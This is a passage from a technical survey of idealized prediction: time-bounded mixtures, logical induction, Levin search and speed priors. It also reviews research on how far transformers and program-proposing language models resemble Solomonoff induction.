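A learner can sometimes predict an important feature of the data even if it can't predict the data itself. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with T rounds. In each round the learner sees an item, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then learns the correct label. An unknown process generates the items, and each item may depend in complicated ways on all the earlier ones. For example, the items might be pseudorandom numbers, with a label of 1 for every number above an unknown cutoff. No efficient algorithm can predict the next number, but the cutoff is much easier to learn.

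Voitovych and colleagues prove that one algorithm learns the labels under every process that a program can sample from within a given polynomial time p. The theorem has three further conditions:

- A single function determines all the labels, and it is fixed before the process generates any items.
- The function belongs to a known class with VC dimension d, the largest number of items that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For cutoffs on a number line, d = 1.
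- The learner has access to a subroutine that finds a function in the class that fits any given set of labeled examples, if there is one.

The algorithm's running time is polynomial in T^d and p(T). Let K be the length of the shortest program that samples from the process within the time limit. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes is at most

d log₂ T + d · K² · 2^K.

Since some function in the class labels every item correctly, this is also the regret (the number of mistakes beyond those the best function makes).

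The algorithm first samples artificial sequences from a time-bounded universal distribution, which is easy. It then lists every way that functions in the class can label a sample of N items from these sequences. There are only about N^d labelings, and the algorithm fits a candidate function to each. During the game, it predicts with a randomly chosen candidate and lowers the weight of each candidate that makes a mistake. One-way functions are not an obstacle because the algorithm never has to compute how the universal distribution would continue the actual sequence.

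The bound grows very quickly with the complexity of the process. For d = 1 and K = 30, the second term is nearly a trillion mistakes, so the bound is uninformative until the game has more rounds than that. The growing mixture of fast programs has a similar exponential constant. Voitovych and colleagues also describe a version that takes time exponential in T and makes about d log₂ T + dK mistakes. For the same d and K, that is about 50 mistakes in a million rounds, again ignoring constant factors.

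The theorem doesn't contradict the pseudorandom example, because applying it there would require a subroutine that breaks the generator. Each opening segment of the generator's output would be an item, the next bit would be its label, and each seed would define one labeling function. The subroutine would then have to find a seed that fits the observed bits.

Voitovych and colleagues show that if the true function isn't in the class, a learner that can only sample whole sequences may make a constant fraction more mistakes than the best function in the class, even when the functions are just cutoffs on a line. A learner that can also sample continuations of the sequence so far avoids this problem and runs in time polynomial in T, given a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function. If one-way functions exist, however, sampling continuations from the universal distribution is infeasible.

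### Logical induction

With limited time, a predictor can be uncertain about a program's output even if it knows the program exactly. For example, a short program can compute the digits of π, but someone who hasn't run it may not know whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Solomonoff's theory doesn't account for this kind of uncertainty, because the definition of M takes the output of every program as given.

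*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for such cases based on a market. Each logical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A computable procedure sets the prices every day, and each share's price serves as the probability of its sentence. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which reveal what the shares are worth.

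A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares, and it is efficient if a program can compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders must depend continuously on the prices. Without this rule, a trader could exploit any price for the sentence "this sentence's price is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above. Under the rule, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

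A trader's possible gains and losses are those consistent with what has been proved so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose shares in sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" kept trading at 30 cents, although only about a tenth of the sentences are true. A trader who sold these shares would gain an average of 20 cents on each, and could limit the risk by betting only a small part of its wealth at a time. A logical inductor must therefore move the prices toward 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. In that case, the prices must come to reflect that method's predictions, often long before anyone could calculate the digits directly.

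Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist and that their probabilities dominate M in the limit. No computer can calculate those limiting probabilities to a known accuracy, because Hutter showed that no probability assignment that can be calculated to a known accuracy dominates even all the computable ones.

The diagonal argument limits logical inductors too. If a program could compute the prices in polynomial time, an efficient trader could run it in advance. The trader could then buy shares in the correct bits of a sequence whose nth bit is the one the market considers less likely on day n, paying about 50 cents or less per share. A logical inductor therefore needs more time than the traders it protects against. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a stricter definition of an efficient trader would allow faster but weaker inductors.

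For sequence prediction, this standard is much less precise than a bound on log loss. It rules out unlimited profits, but it doesn't limit how long the prices can take to improve. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the known bounds on convergence as poor and their algorithm as impractical. The mixture of 30-bit programs has a guarantee from the first symbol, but only against programs short and fast enough to be in it.

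## The speed prior

A time-bounded mixture gives no weight to a program that exceeds the time limit, even by a single step. A speed prior instead gives every program, however slow, some weight, and lowers that weight gradually as the running time grows. The rate of decrease comes from a method of searching through programs.

### Kt complexity and Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that counts time as well as information. The Kt complexity of a string x is

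Kt(x) = the smallest value of L + log₂ t among all programs that print x,

where L is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time counts as much as one extra bit of program, so a million steps add about 20 bits. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) applies the same sum to language models, with thinking tokens as the unit of time.

The logarithm comes from Levin search, which looks for a program whose output passes a given test, such as whether two numbers multiply to a third. The search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of L bits a share 2^−L of the time. These shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. A program of L bits that needs t steps therefore finishes after the search has taken about 2^L · t steps, and the logarithm of that number is L + log₂ t. Kt(x) is thus roughly the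 logarithm of the time the search takes to print x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide by Hutter, notes that this makes Kt computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

Levin recalls that Kolmogorov's work on complexity, which also relies on a universal machine, led him to this search. It takes up to about 2^L times as long as the best program for the problem, where L is that program's length in bits. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but if the best factoring program has 1,000 bits, it is about 10^301. The algorithm in Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* avoids most of this factor by also searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast. The proof search adds a fixed amount of time, which can be just as prohibitive.

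### Two speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* in 2000. He started from the postulate that the total probability of all strings that take more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

His definition divides Levin search into phases. In phase i, every program of L ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−L) steps, so each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. The prior gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i) and each program within it a weight of 2^(−L). A program that needs t steps first finishes in a phase numbered about L + log₂ t, whose weight is about 2^(−L)/t. Multiplying the two weights gives about 2^(−2L)/t. The length counts twice because a longer program has a lower weight within each phase and also first finishes in a later phase, which has a lower weight itself.

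Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that this formula matches Schmidhuber's prior up to a constant factor. They also proposed a variant that counts the length only once:

Schmidhuber's prior: S(x) ≈ Σ 2^−2L/t

2016 variant: S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−L/t

Both sums are over the programs that print x. Each term of the variant is 2 to the power −(L + log₂ t), and Kt is the minimum value of L + log₂ t.

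Suppose programs A and B both print the data seen so far. A is 100 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, while B is 90 bits long and takes a billion.

| Prior | Weight of a program | Relative weight of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | 2^−L | B ahead by 1,024 to 1 |
| 2016 variant | 2^−L/t | A ahead by about 977 to 1 |
| Schmidhuber's | 2^−2L/t | B ahead by about 1.05 to 1 |

Under Schmidhuber's original definition, which uses whole-numbered phases, A and B have exactly equal weight. A finishes in phase 110 and B in phase 120, but B is ten bits shorter, which offsets the ten extra phases.

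The time t covers the whole sequence so far, so the programs' relative weights keep changing as data arrive, even between programs that have predicted equally well. If one program takes n steps to print n symbols and another takes n², the slower program's weight relative to the faster one's shrinks by a factor of n, which is a million after a million symbols. Under both priors, only programs about as fast as the fastest one matter in the long run.

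### How well speed priors predict

The simplest case is a sequence that a deterministic program prints. As with any mixture, the program's weight limits the total log loss after n symbols. The limit is L + log₂ t bits for the variant and 2L + log₂ t bits for Schmidhuber's prior. If a 30-bit program takes at most n² steps for the nth symbol, it takes at most 10^18 steps to print a million symbols. These steps add about 60 bits, so the limit is about 90 bits for the variant and 120 bits for Schmidhuber's prior. The growing mixture of fast programs could lose about a billion bits before it included this program.

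A gradual penalty thus replaces the constant 2^L with L or 2L and removes the need to choose a polynomial time limit in advance, but it adds a term to the bound that grows with the logarithm of the running time. Some growth is unavoidable without rescaling. Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so the variant gives any string of n symbols a probability of at most 1/n, and its total loss is at least log₂ n bits even on a sequence of ones. Speed priors in this form are therefore not universal in the strict sense, which requires a constant bound on the extra loss.

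Filan and colleagues consider random sources that are estimable in polynomial time, meaning that a polynomial-time program can calculate the probability of any string to within a constant factor. They prove that Dₙ, the variant's expected extra log loss on such a source, grows at most in proportion to log n, with a constant that depends on the source.

They also turn this into a bound on wrong guesses. If a predictor that knows the source makes E wrong guesses on average in n symbols, the variant makes at most

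2Dₙ + 2√(E · Dₙ)

more, where Dₙ uses natural logarithms. With Dₙ = 50 and E = 100,000, that is about 4,600 extra errors. If the source is deterministic, E is zero and the bound is 100 errors.

The proof treats a random string x as the output of a decoder. If a source's probabilities μ(x) can be estimated quickly, the decoder can reconstruct x from about −log₂ μ(x) bits in polynomial time. The decoder and those bits form a program for x, which the variant weights by μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n. The logarithm of this polynomial is the logarithmic term in the bound.

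The same proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior, which counts the bits twice and so gives the program a weight based on μ(x)². For fair coin flips, the resulting bound allows n extra bits of loss on n symbols, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's prior makes only logarithmically many errors on deterministic polynomial-time sequences. They leave random sources open and suspect that no similar bound holds for them.

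The squaring could distort predictions for a random source such as a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the shortest program for each continuation has most of the weight, the prior would favor heads by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Schmidhuber's theory avoids random sources by assuming that a deterministic program computes everything we observe.

### What the priors cost to compute

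Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, both speed priors are computable to any desired relative accuracy. Filan and colleagues give these upper bounds on the time:

| Input | Schmidhuber's prior | 2016 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n symbols | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| The start of a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial in n | exponential in a power of n |

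The better predictor therefore takes much more computation. To approximate either prior, an algorithm runs the phases in order and adds up the weights of the programs that print x. It can stop once the unfinished programs have too little total weight to matter. For Schmidhuber's prior, everything after phase k adds at most 2^−k, so ten phases reduce the remainder to less than a thousandth. For the variant, very long programs that run quickly could still add about 2/k after phase k. Reducing that to a thousandth takes about 2,000 phases, each roughly twice as long as the last. In practice the remainder has to be far smaller than a thousandth, because the probability of x is usually tiny.

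No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior closely on every string. If one could, the diagonal argument would give a sequence computable in polynomial time on which the prior's predictions are always wrong, but the bounds allow only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence. The polynomial running time in the table doesn't contradict this, because the polynomial for each sequence depends on the program that generates it.

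Exact calculation is possible when program length and running time are tightly limited. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions (only about 30 bits) for a machine with five kinds of instruction, and ran each for at most 1,024 steps. For some of their tasks, they weighted each program by its length and by a code for its running time, much as in Kt.

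### The labor of finding the program

Approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time, but with a large constant factor. If a program of L bits prints the sequence in f(n) steps, the algorithm needs at least about 2^(2L) · f(n) steps to approximate the prior. For a 30-bit program, the factor 2^(2L) is already about 10^18. Polynomial-time bounds omit this factor because it doesn't depend on n.

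A program's weight reflects how long it takes to run, not how long it would take to find. Suppose a 1,000-bit program consists of a secure pseudorandom generator and its 256-bit seed, and prints a million bits in a billion steps. The time penalty adds only about 30 bits, because it covers a single run of the generator with the right seed. The variant therefore loses at most about 1,030 bits on this output, and Schmidhuber's prior at most about 2,030, while any efficient predictor loses nearly a million if the seed is random.

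Levin search would take about 2^1,030 steps to reach the same program. But log loss grows only with the logarithm of that number, so a search that is impossible in practice corresponds to a loss of only 1,030 bits. The speed prior is therefore still an idealization that assumes practically unlimited computation, even though every program with much weight may be fast.

Schmidhuber accepts this consequence and applies it to physics. He argues that if the speed prior describes our universe, apparent randomness, such as the timing of beta decay, must come from a fast pseudorandom generator that physicists should try to discover. He concedes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that the search has no known upper limit on how long it would take.

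### Whether slow explanations deserve a penalty

Schmidhuber's main argument is that whatever computes the data must have limited resources. Solomonoff's prior gives a high probability to some data that have a short program but are extremely hard to compute, which he considers implausible. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he compares the world to an ordinary computer, where most files take microseconds to generate, a few take hours and very few take days.

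Physics is the main counterexample to the speed prior. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay that collects arguments on both sides, notes that the central formula of the standard model of particle physics fits on one page, while quantum systems are notoriously hard to simulate. Physicists know many faster approximations that give nearly the same results, but there is no sign that nature uses them. A prior based on length alone therefore seems to predict physics better. A commenter on another essay, *Efficient Induction*, calls the speed prior "flat-out falsified" by the amount of computation physics requires.

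This objection is stronger for larger systems. The standard way to simulate 300 interacting two-state particles exactly on an ordinary computer keeps track of 2^300 numbers. Under the 2016 variant, this adds at least 300 bits to the theory's penalty, which a moderate amount of data could outweigh. For a speck of matter with 10^18 particles, the same method adds about 10^18 bits. A theory that fits all observations so far but needs less computation would then have far more weight than quantum mechanics, even if its description were much longer.

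The speed prior therefore favors theories in which quantum mechanics stops being exact for large systems, so Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, predicted that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well". A quantum computer that factored numbers far beyond the reach of ordinary machines would be strong evidence against his view.

*Efficient Induction* suggests avoiding the objection by measuring running time on a quantum computer. Physical laws appear to be local, so a quantum circuit could update the state of the universe with work proportional to the universe's size. Even 10^120 steps would then add only about 400 bits. But the choice of reference machine then matters much more than it does for Solomonoff's prior, where a different universal machine changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant. If one machine is exponentially faster than another on some problem,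 the difference in log₂ t grows with the size of the problem.

Speed may also be a better guide to some phenomena than to fundamental physics. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of brains, which evolved to save energy and perform relatively few sequential steps. A predictor of human behavior might therefore benefit from favoring fast programs.

The same essay warns that a preference for speed can lead to rules that fail in new conditions. Suppose a learner observes bouncing spheres that have collided only with their neighbors so far. A program that checks only neighboring pairs is faster than one that checks all pairs, but it fails once the spheres mix. With an extreme preference for speed, the best program may be a table that stores the data. The logarithm in Kt limits this danger. If checking only neighbors makes the program 100 times faster, its Kt score falls by less than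 7 bits, and the extra code for identifying neighbors could easily be longer than that. Storing a table of a million random-looking bits adds about a million bits to the program's length, far more than the Kt score could drop from the faster running time.

Ebtekar and colleagues leave running time out of their ideal predictor. They study how well a predictor can use data when computation is unlimited, and treat the trade-off between data and time as a separate problem. From that standpoint, a long running time is not evidence that a program didn't generate the data, although it may prevent a real predictor from using that program.

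## Which idealized predictor a transformer resembles

Solomonoff induction, speed priors and time-bounded mixtures all average over programs and give short programs more weight, but they differ in how they treat slow programs. The table compares them with one forward pass of a transformer.

| Predictor | Limit on time | Preference for short descriptions | Averaging over hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
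| Solomonoff induction | none | 2^−L for L bits | all programs |
| Speed prior | none, but slower programs get less weight | 2^−L or 2^−2L | all programs |
| Time-bounded mixture | a fixed number of steps | 2^−L | all programs within the limit |
| Forward pass | a fixed number of layers | depends on training | depends on training |

Judged by computation time, a transformer's forward pass is closest to the time-bounded mixture. It is harder to establish which hypotheses the transformer favors and how it averages over them, because both depend on how training changes its weights.

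### Depth and total running time

Under the 2016 variant of the speed prior, a program that takes 1,000 times as long as another of the same length has a thousandth of its weight, which ten bits of evidence can offset. But if computing the next symbol takes more successive steps than a transformer's layers provide, and there is no shortcut, the transformer can't compute it in a forward pass, however much evidence the text contains.

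Suppose a source prints random numbers, each followed by the result of squaring it 10,000 times modulo a fixed number that is hard to factor. If the squarings make the correct program 10,000 times slower than one that prints guesses, the speed prior lowers the correct program's weight by about 13 bits. Predicting a single large result correctly more than makes up for this penalty, because the result contains many more bits of information. If cryptographers are right that iterated squaring has no shortcut, a model with 61 layers that has to answer immediately would keep predicting the results poorly.

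A speed prior also counts total steps, while the limit on a forward pass applies only to successive steps. With a window of a million tokens, one attention head compares about half a trillion pairs of positions in one layer. A speed prior would lower a program's weight by about 39 bits for that many steps, but these comparisons add nothing to the depth of a forward pass. A calculation that needs all 61 layers also takes no longer than one that needs two. A chain of thought raises the limit on successive steps, but a maximum number of tokens is still a cutoff rather than a gradual penalty.

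### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

A language model learns in two ways. Training changes its weights, and afterwards the text in the context window changes its predictions without changing the weights.

If a transformer is trained on sequences of coin tosses, with one of the nine coins chosen at random for each sequence, the nine-coin mixture has the lowest possible average loss. A well-trained model therefore gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.63 after a single head. The same reasoning works for any collection of sources. As Li and Teng explain, a model with the lowest possible average loss weights each source in proportion to the product of how often the source occurred in training and the probability that source gives to the text so far.

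If training succeeds, the training objective therefore leads a transformer to average over hypotheses within the context, but not to prefer short programs. The hypotheses' weights at the start of a context reflect the training data, so a model of ordinary text favors short programs only to the extent that the text does.

A model can nearly match the ideal mixture on average and still predict rare sources badly. For example, a model might copy the mixture except after one opening segment, to which the mixture gives probability 2^−30, and then assign probability 1/2 to each of the next million symbols. So few sequences begin this way that the average loss per sequence rises by less than a thousandth of a bit. But if a 30-bit program always begins this way, the model loses about a million bits on symbols that the mixture predicts almost perfectly. Li and Teng use this construction to prove that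 the extra error on a source of weight w can be as large as the shortfall in training divided by w, up to a constant factor. Giving an important family of sources a fixed share of the training data limits the average extra error on that family, however rare it was before.

Solomonoff's theory has no separate training stage. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, objects that earlier comparisons with language models overlook this. Joining all the training documents into one long sequence would make their order part of the data, and a predictor might learn that someone had sorted them. Young instead puts a prior over universal machines and multiplies each machine's weight by the probability it gives to each document. The machines that make the documents easy to describe end up with most of the weight.

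The general bound on mixtures keeps the extra loss on the whole dataset, compared with any one machine, below a constant, so the extra loss per document shrinks to zero as the number of documents grows. Young also proves that each of these hierarchical mixtures is Solomonoff's mixture for some universal machine, so ideal training amounts to choosing a better reference machine. The theorem gives a standard for learning in the weights but no evidence that gradient descent meets it.

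Ebtekar and colleagues instead put background knowledge on an extra tape that the universal machine can read. For a pretrained model, the tape could hold the training data or the weights. They prove that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by at most roughly the number of bits of information about the new data that are in its code but not on the tape. With the tape, a program's length is measured given the background, which is a more reasonable standard for a language model than the length of a program written from scratch.

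### The share of weight space

Learning in the weights can favor some functions over others before it sees any data. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound for an idealized version of it. A Bayesian learner starts with a uniform distribution over all weight settings in a large cube, updates it on the data and averages the predictions of all the networks. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label for each of N inputs. For any single setting w,

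loss of the average ≤ loss of w + C(w, ε) + Nε,

where the losses are expected totals in bits. C(w, ε) is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the cube in which networks behave like w. "Like w" means that their log-probabilities differ from those of w by at most ε on every possible input. If that share is 2^−1,000 and ε is 0.0001, the average loses at most 1,100 bits more than w over a million inputs.

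The proof is the two-line calculation for mixtures, with a region of weight space in place of a single predictor. The networks in the region have a total weight of 2^−C in the mixture, and the loss of each is at most Nε bits more than that of w. The bound holds wherever the inputs come from. For example, it still holds if the pictures to be classified change from animals outdoors to animals indoors, although it is only useful if some setting w does well on both.

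Bushnaq points out that a uniform distribution over programs favors short ones, so a uniform distribution over weights may also favor simplicity. Of all 100-bit strings, a fraction 2^−30 begin with any given 30-bit program. If the machine never reads the other 70 bits, these strings all do the same thing, and the program gets the same weight as under Solomonoff's rule.

Networks can work similarly. Suppose a network has a million weights, and computing a function requires setting 1,000 of them to within a thousandth of their range. If the others can take any value, C is about 10,000 bits. If all million weights must be this precise, C is about 10 million bits.

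Bushnaq then compares the average over networks with a mixture of programs that have limited time and memory. The first of two conjectures is that the mixture predicts as well as the average, apart from a constant for describing the architecture and a small rounding error. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true because a program with enough time can simulate a network.

The second conjecture reverses the comparison. For every program p of L bits within the limits, the average over networks would lose at most

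L + C(U) + Nε

bits more than p, where C(U) is the cost of building the bounded universal machine U inside the network. If both conjectures were true, replacing a mixture of programs with a network would be almost like switching to another programming language. Bayesian learning over weights would then be about as good as a time-bounded mixture.

Bushnaq doubts the second conjecture, which is probably false for networks in general because the definition covers any function with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, which can't simulate a computer. Transformers with a chain of thought can simulate one, but their unused weights complicated Bushnaq's attempts to prove the conjecture for them. A machine never reads the bits after the end of a program, whereas a network's unused weights can disturb the computation. Preventing this requires extra constraints, and the bound then multiplies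 L by a factor greater than 1.

With a factor of 2, a 1,000-bit program would carry a 2,000-bit penalty. The penalty is still a constant, so the average would remain universal for the bounded programs. But a program 10 bits longer than another could start with about a millionth of the shorter program's weight instead of about a thousandth. Bushnaq leaves open whether a cleverer construction would remove the factor or whether the architecture needs some further property.

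The evidence is firmer for a weaker preference, toward functions that narrow networks can compute. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that these functions take up a disproportionately large part of the weight space of much wider networks. Small networks are related to short programs, but Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the preference extends to all short programs.

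### Small weights and short programs

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights instead of an average over many, and weight decay pushes that setting toward small values. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that small weights correspond to short programs in a certain kind of looped transformer. Each weight in this transformer is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum. The network repeats one block until it halts, and its context grows by one position per loop, so it can simulate any Turing machine.

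The weight norm here is the sum of |w|^p over all weights w, which for p = 2 is the sum of squares. For a function f, let N(f) be the smallest such sum among networks that compute f, divided by δ^p. Musat's theorem is that

N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so if a network that computes f has k nonzero weights, N is at least k. A program can describe this network by listing each nonzero weight's value, which takes a constant number of bits, and its position, which takes about log₂ k bits. The shortest program for f, whose length is K, therefore has at most about k log₂ k bits. This means that k, and so N, must be at least about K/log₂ K.

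For the other direction, Musat stores the shortest program in the pattern of zeros and nonzeros in a large matrix. A small circuit reads the pattern entry by entry, and the rest of the network runs the program.

For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights. Convergence is slow, and at that program length Musat's construction uses a matrix with about 2,500 rows and columns and 375,000 nonzero entries, more than seven times the limiting value.

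The theorem has no term for running time. A function that takes a trillion loops to compute needs no larger weights than one that takes ten, if their shortest programs are equally long and long enough for the formula to apply. In such a network, a preference for small weights is therefore closer to Solomonoff's prior than to a speed prior.

The theorem doesn't cover transformers with a fixed number of layers, which can't run most of these programs. For networks without loops, Musat cites a result by Arthur Jacot that relates the weight norm to the size of the smallest circuit for a function. Circuit size measures total computation, so in those networks small weights also favor functions that take less computation.

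### The best program and the average over programs

Musat also compares weight decay with a two-part code, which first describes a function f and then the data given f. The code's length is K(f) plus the log loss of f on the data. The usual training objective replaces K(f) with λ times the weight norm. If λ is about log₂ of the shortest total code length, divided by δ^p, each nonzero weight adds about as many bits to the objective as it takes to describe the weight's position. The function that minimizes the objective then has a two-part code close to the shortest possible, and the ratio of their lengths approaches 1 as the tasks become more complex. The difference in bits can still be large. If the shortest code is a million bits long, a ratio of 1.01 means 10,000 extra bits.

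Shaw and colleagues get a stronger guarantee from other objectives. They call a two-part code universal if, for any data, its best total length is at most a constant above that of any other two-part code. No finite transformer can provide such a code, because its layers and context window limit the programs it can run. They therefore consider a family of transformers with growing limits on time and memory. The family is asymptotically optimal if each member's best code is longer than the best code using programs within the same limits by at most a constant that does not depend on the limits or the data.

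The proof that such families exist fixes most of the weights so that the transformer acts as an interpreter, and stores the program in learned vectors placed before the input. A weight setting that stores an L-bit program gets probability 2^−L, and every setting outside this construction gets zero. This encodes a prior over programs in the transformer's weights, but it doesn't describe which weights ordinary training tends to produce.

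A second construction spreads probability over all weight values and in principle works with gradient descent. It reuses the same weights in every layer, so allowing more computation time doesn't make the description longer. Without this sharing or a way to compress the weights, the bound grows with the number of layers and the maximum program length, even for a very short program. These guarantees concern the best possible weights, which the optimizers Shaw and colleagues tried didn't find even for parity.

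Both Musat's result and the two-part codes concern the best single function. This may matter little for compressing data that has already arrived, since Shaw and colleagues expect the best two-part code to be only slightly longer than a Bayesian code that averages over all functions. The difference can be large for predicting data as it arrives. Suppose there are 1,000 programs of equal length, program i prints zeros except for a one at position i, and program 1,000 is the source. A predictor that always follows a single program that fits the data so far might try them in order and make 999 wrong guesses. Averaging over all the programs loses only about 10 bits, and a two-part code for the finished sequence also needs only about 10 bits to pick out the right program.

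A transformer with a single setting of its weights can still avoid these errors by averaging over hypotheses within its context, but Musat's theorem doesn't imply that it does.

Musat also examined whether randomly drawn weights reproduce the universal prior as a whole, and the partial results are negative. When the weights of a growing network are drawn independently from one distribution, the result depends on the expected number of nonzero weights. If that number grows without limit, the probability of getting a network with a small norm shrinks to zero. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still give a reasonable prior over programs.

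We also can't simply give each function a weight that shrinks exponentially with N(f). About 2^1,000 functions can have shortest programs of around 1,000 bits, but N for these is only about 100. With weights of 2^−N, they would add up to about 2^900, and the total grows without limit as longer programs are included. Any other base eventually has the same problem. The link between small weights and the universal prior therefore holds for the best single solution but apparently fails for the whole distribution.

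### Published claims about language models

Any computable predictor, even one that always gives each bit probability 1/2, is trivially a mixture of programs, because a mixture can contain just one program. To support a comparison with Solomonoff induction, one must show that a model spreads its weight over many programs and favors short ones.

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) present theorems that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. They use a language model to compress a text x to about as many bits as the model's log loss on x. They then define a set of programs for x, each containing the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed that determines how the model continues the text. Their approximate prior is the sum of 2^−(program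 length) over all the seeds.

Every program in this sum runs the same language model. The seeds contribute a factor that is the same for every text, so the sum is essentially the model's probability for x, apart from factors that change slowly with the length of x. Wan and Mei predict the next token by dividing two such sums, which gives the model's own prediction times a factor that disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The same calculation would work for a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2, so it shows only that a computable predictor can be written as a program mixture.

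The calculation also leaves out the length of the model's weights, because Wan and Mei build them into the reference machine. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, this moves 112 billion bits into the constant.

Wan and Mei argue that the sum gets closer to M as the training loss falls. A lower loss raises the sum, which never exceeds M, but the gap can remain enormous. For example, when a random block longer than the context window repeats, the sum falls further below M with every copy.

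They also found that, in prompts for classifying text, examples the model had been least confident about helped more than those it had been most confident about, especially with smaller models. Many kinds of learner gain more from examples they don't already handle well, so this result is only weak evidence about which idealized predictor a transformer resembles.

Young and Witbrock offer hypotheses instead of theorems. They cite the proofs that transformers can emulate Turing machines and the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that large random networks contain small subnetworks which, trained alone, perform about as well as the whole network. They suggest that a random network contains something close to every Turing machine, and that training increases the weight of the useful ones. But a subnetwork's presence doesn't determine how much weight it gets, and their argument doesn't show that this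 weight would be 2^−L. They also cite evidence against their view, including experiments by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues in which transformers generalized less well on tasks that require more powerful machines.

A more direct test is to give language models the output of random programs. In a one-week project, a theoretical computer scientist gave 10,000 such binary sequences to several sizes of GPT-2, which was trained only on text. The GPT-2 models' average loss was only slightly higher than that of a transformer trained on such sequences, although that transformer had received only about a tenth of the training used in the original study. All the transformers did much better than statistical models that predict from a fixed number of recent symbols.

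The experiment could have produced strong evidence against the hypothesis but did not. However, most of the sequences were short, and their programs had a time limit, so a model good at spotting repetition might do as well as one that weighs programs. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better, as we would expect them to be if size alone brought models closer to Solomonoff induction. The experimenter concluded that it was still unclear whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work.

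Ebtekar and colleagues make the broadest case, which they call preliminary. They combine evidence that networks favor simple functions, studies in which learning in context resembles Bayesian inference, and successful training on the output of random programs. They add that such training can't by itself explain good predictions on new inputs, because many functions fit the training data equally well, so some of the preference for simple functions must come from the architecture or the training method. The evidence supports a preference for simplicity, but it doesn't establish whether program length, circuit size or some other measure describes that preference best.

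Young and Witbrock suggest two weaker hypotheses. Transformers may resemble Solomonoff inductors with limited memory, or they may resemble mixtures of simpler machines, such as finite automata. Both hypotheses fit the known memory limits better. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, a mixture of all finite automata can still do more than a transformer can in a single pass, as the permutation example shows. A mixture of shallow predictors with limited memory, weighted largely by the training data, is a closer match. With a chain of thought, the mixture can also include programs that run within the token limit.

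## Language models that propose programs

A system can also average over programs explicitly by having a language model write them and an interpreter run them. The interpreter tests the programs against the data and carries out long computations that don't fit in a forward pass.

### From proposals to a posterior

Suppose the data are the numbers 2 and 4, and the system has to predict the next number. It can proceed as follows:

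1. The model reads the data and writes several programs that might have produced them, such as "print 2n", "print 2ⁿ" and "print n + 1".
2. An interpreter runs each program for a limited time.
3. The system drops "print n + 1", which prints 2 and then 3, or returns it to the model with its output for revision.
4. The surviving programs run one step further and print 6 and 8. The system averages these predictions, using a weight for each program.

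Bayes' rule supplies the weights. Let q(p) be the probability that the model writes program p before it has seen the data x, and let Pr(x | p) be the probability that p gives to x. The posterior weight of p is

Pr(p | x) = q(p) · Pr(x | p) / Σ q(r) · Pr(x | r), summed over all programs r.

Here q is the prior, and Pr(x | p) is the likelihood, which is 1 or 0 if the program makes no random choices. Solomonoff induction uses 2^−L instead of q(p). The general bound on mixtures holds for any prior, so the average over programs loses at most log₂(1/q(p)) bits more than p does. If the model writes a 60-bit program with probability 2^−12, the extra loss relative to that program is at most 12 bits, compared with 60 under Solomonoff induction's prior.

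Apart from rounding, a transformer gives every token a positive probability, so every program has some weight. The full sum over programs would therefore be universal for programs that run within the time limit, even if the model weighted them poorly. But the sum has infinitely many terms, so real systems have to estimate it from samples.

### Weighted samples and single programs

The simplest estimate draws programs from q and averages the predictions of those that fit the data. Deterministic programs need no further weights, because each appears in proportion to its prior probability. However, nearly all the samples will fail to fit, because the model generates them without the data as input.

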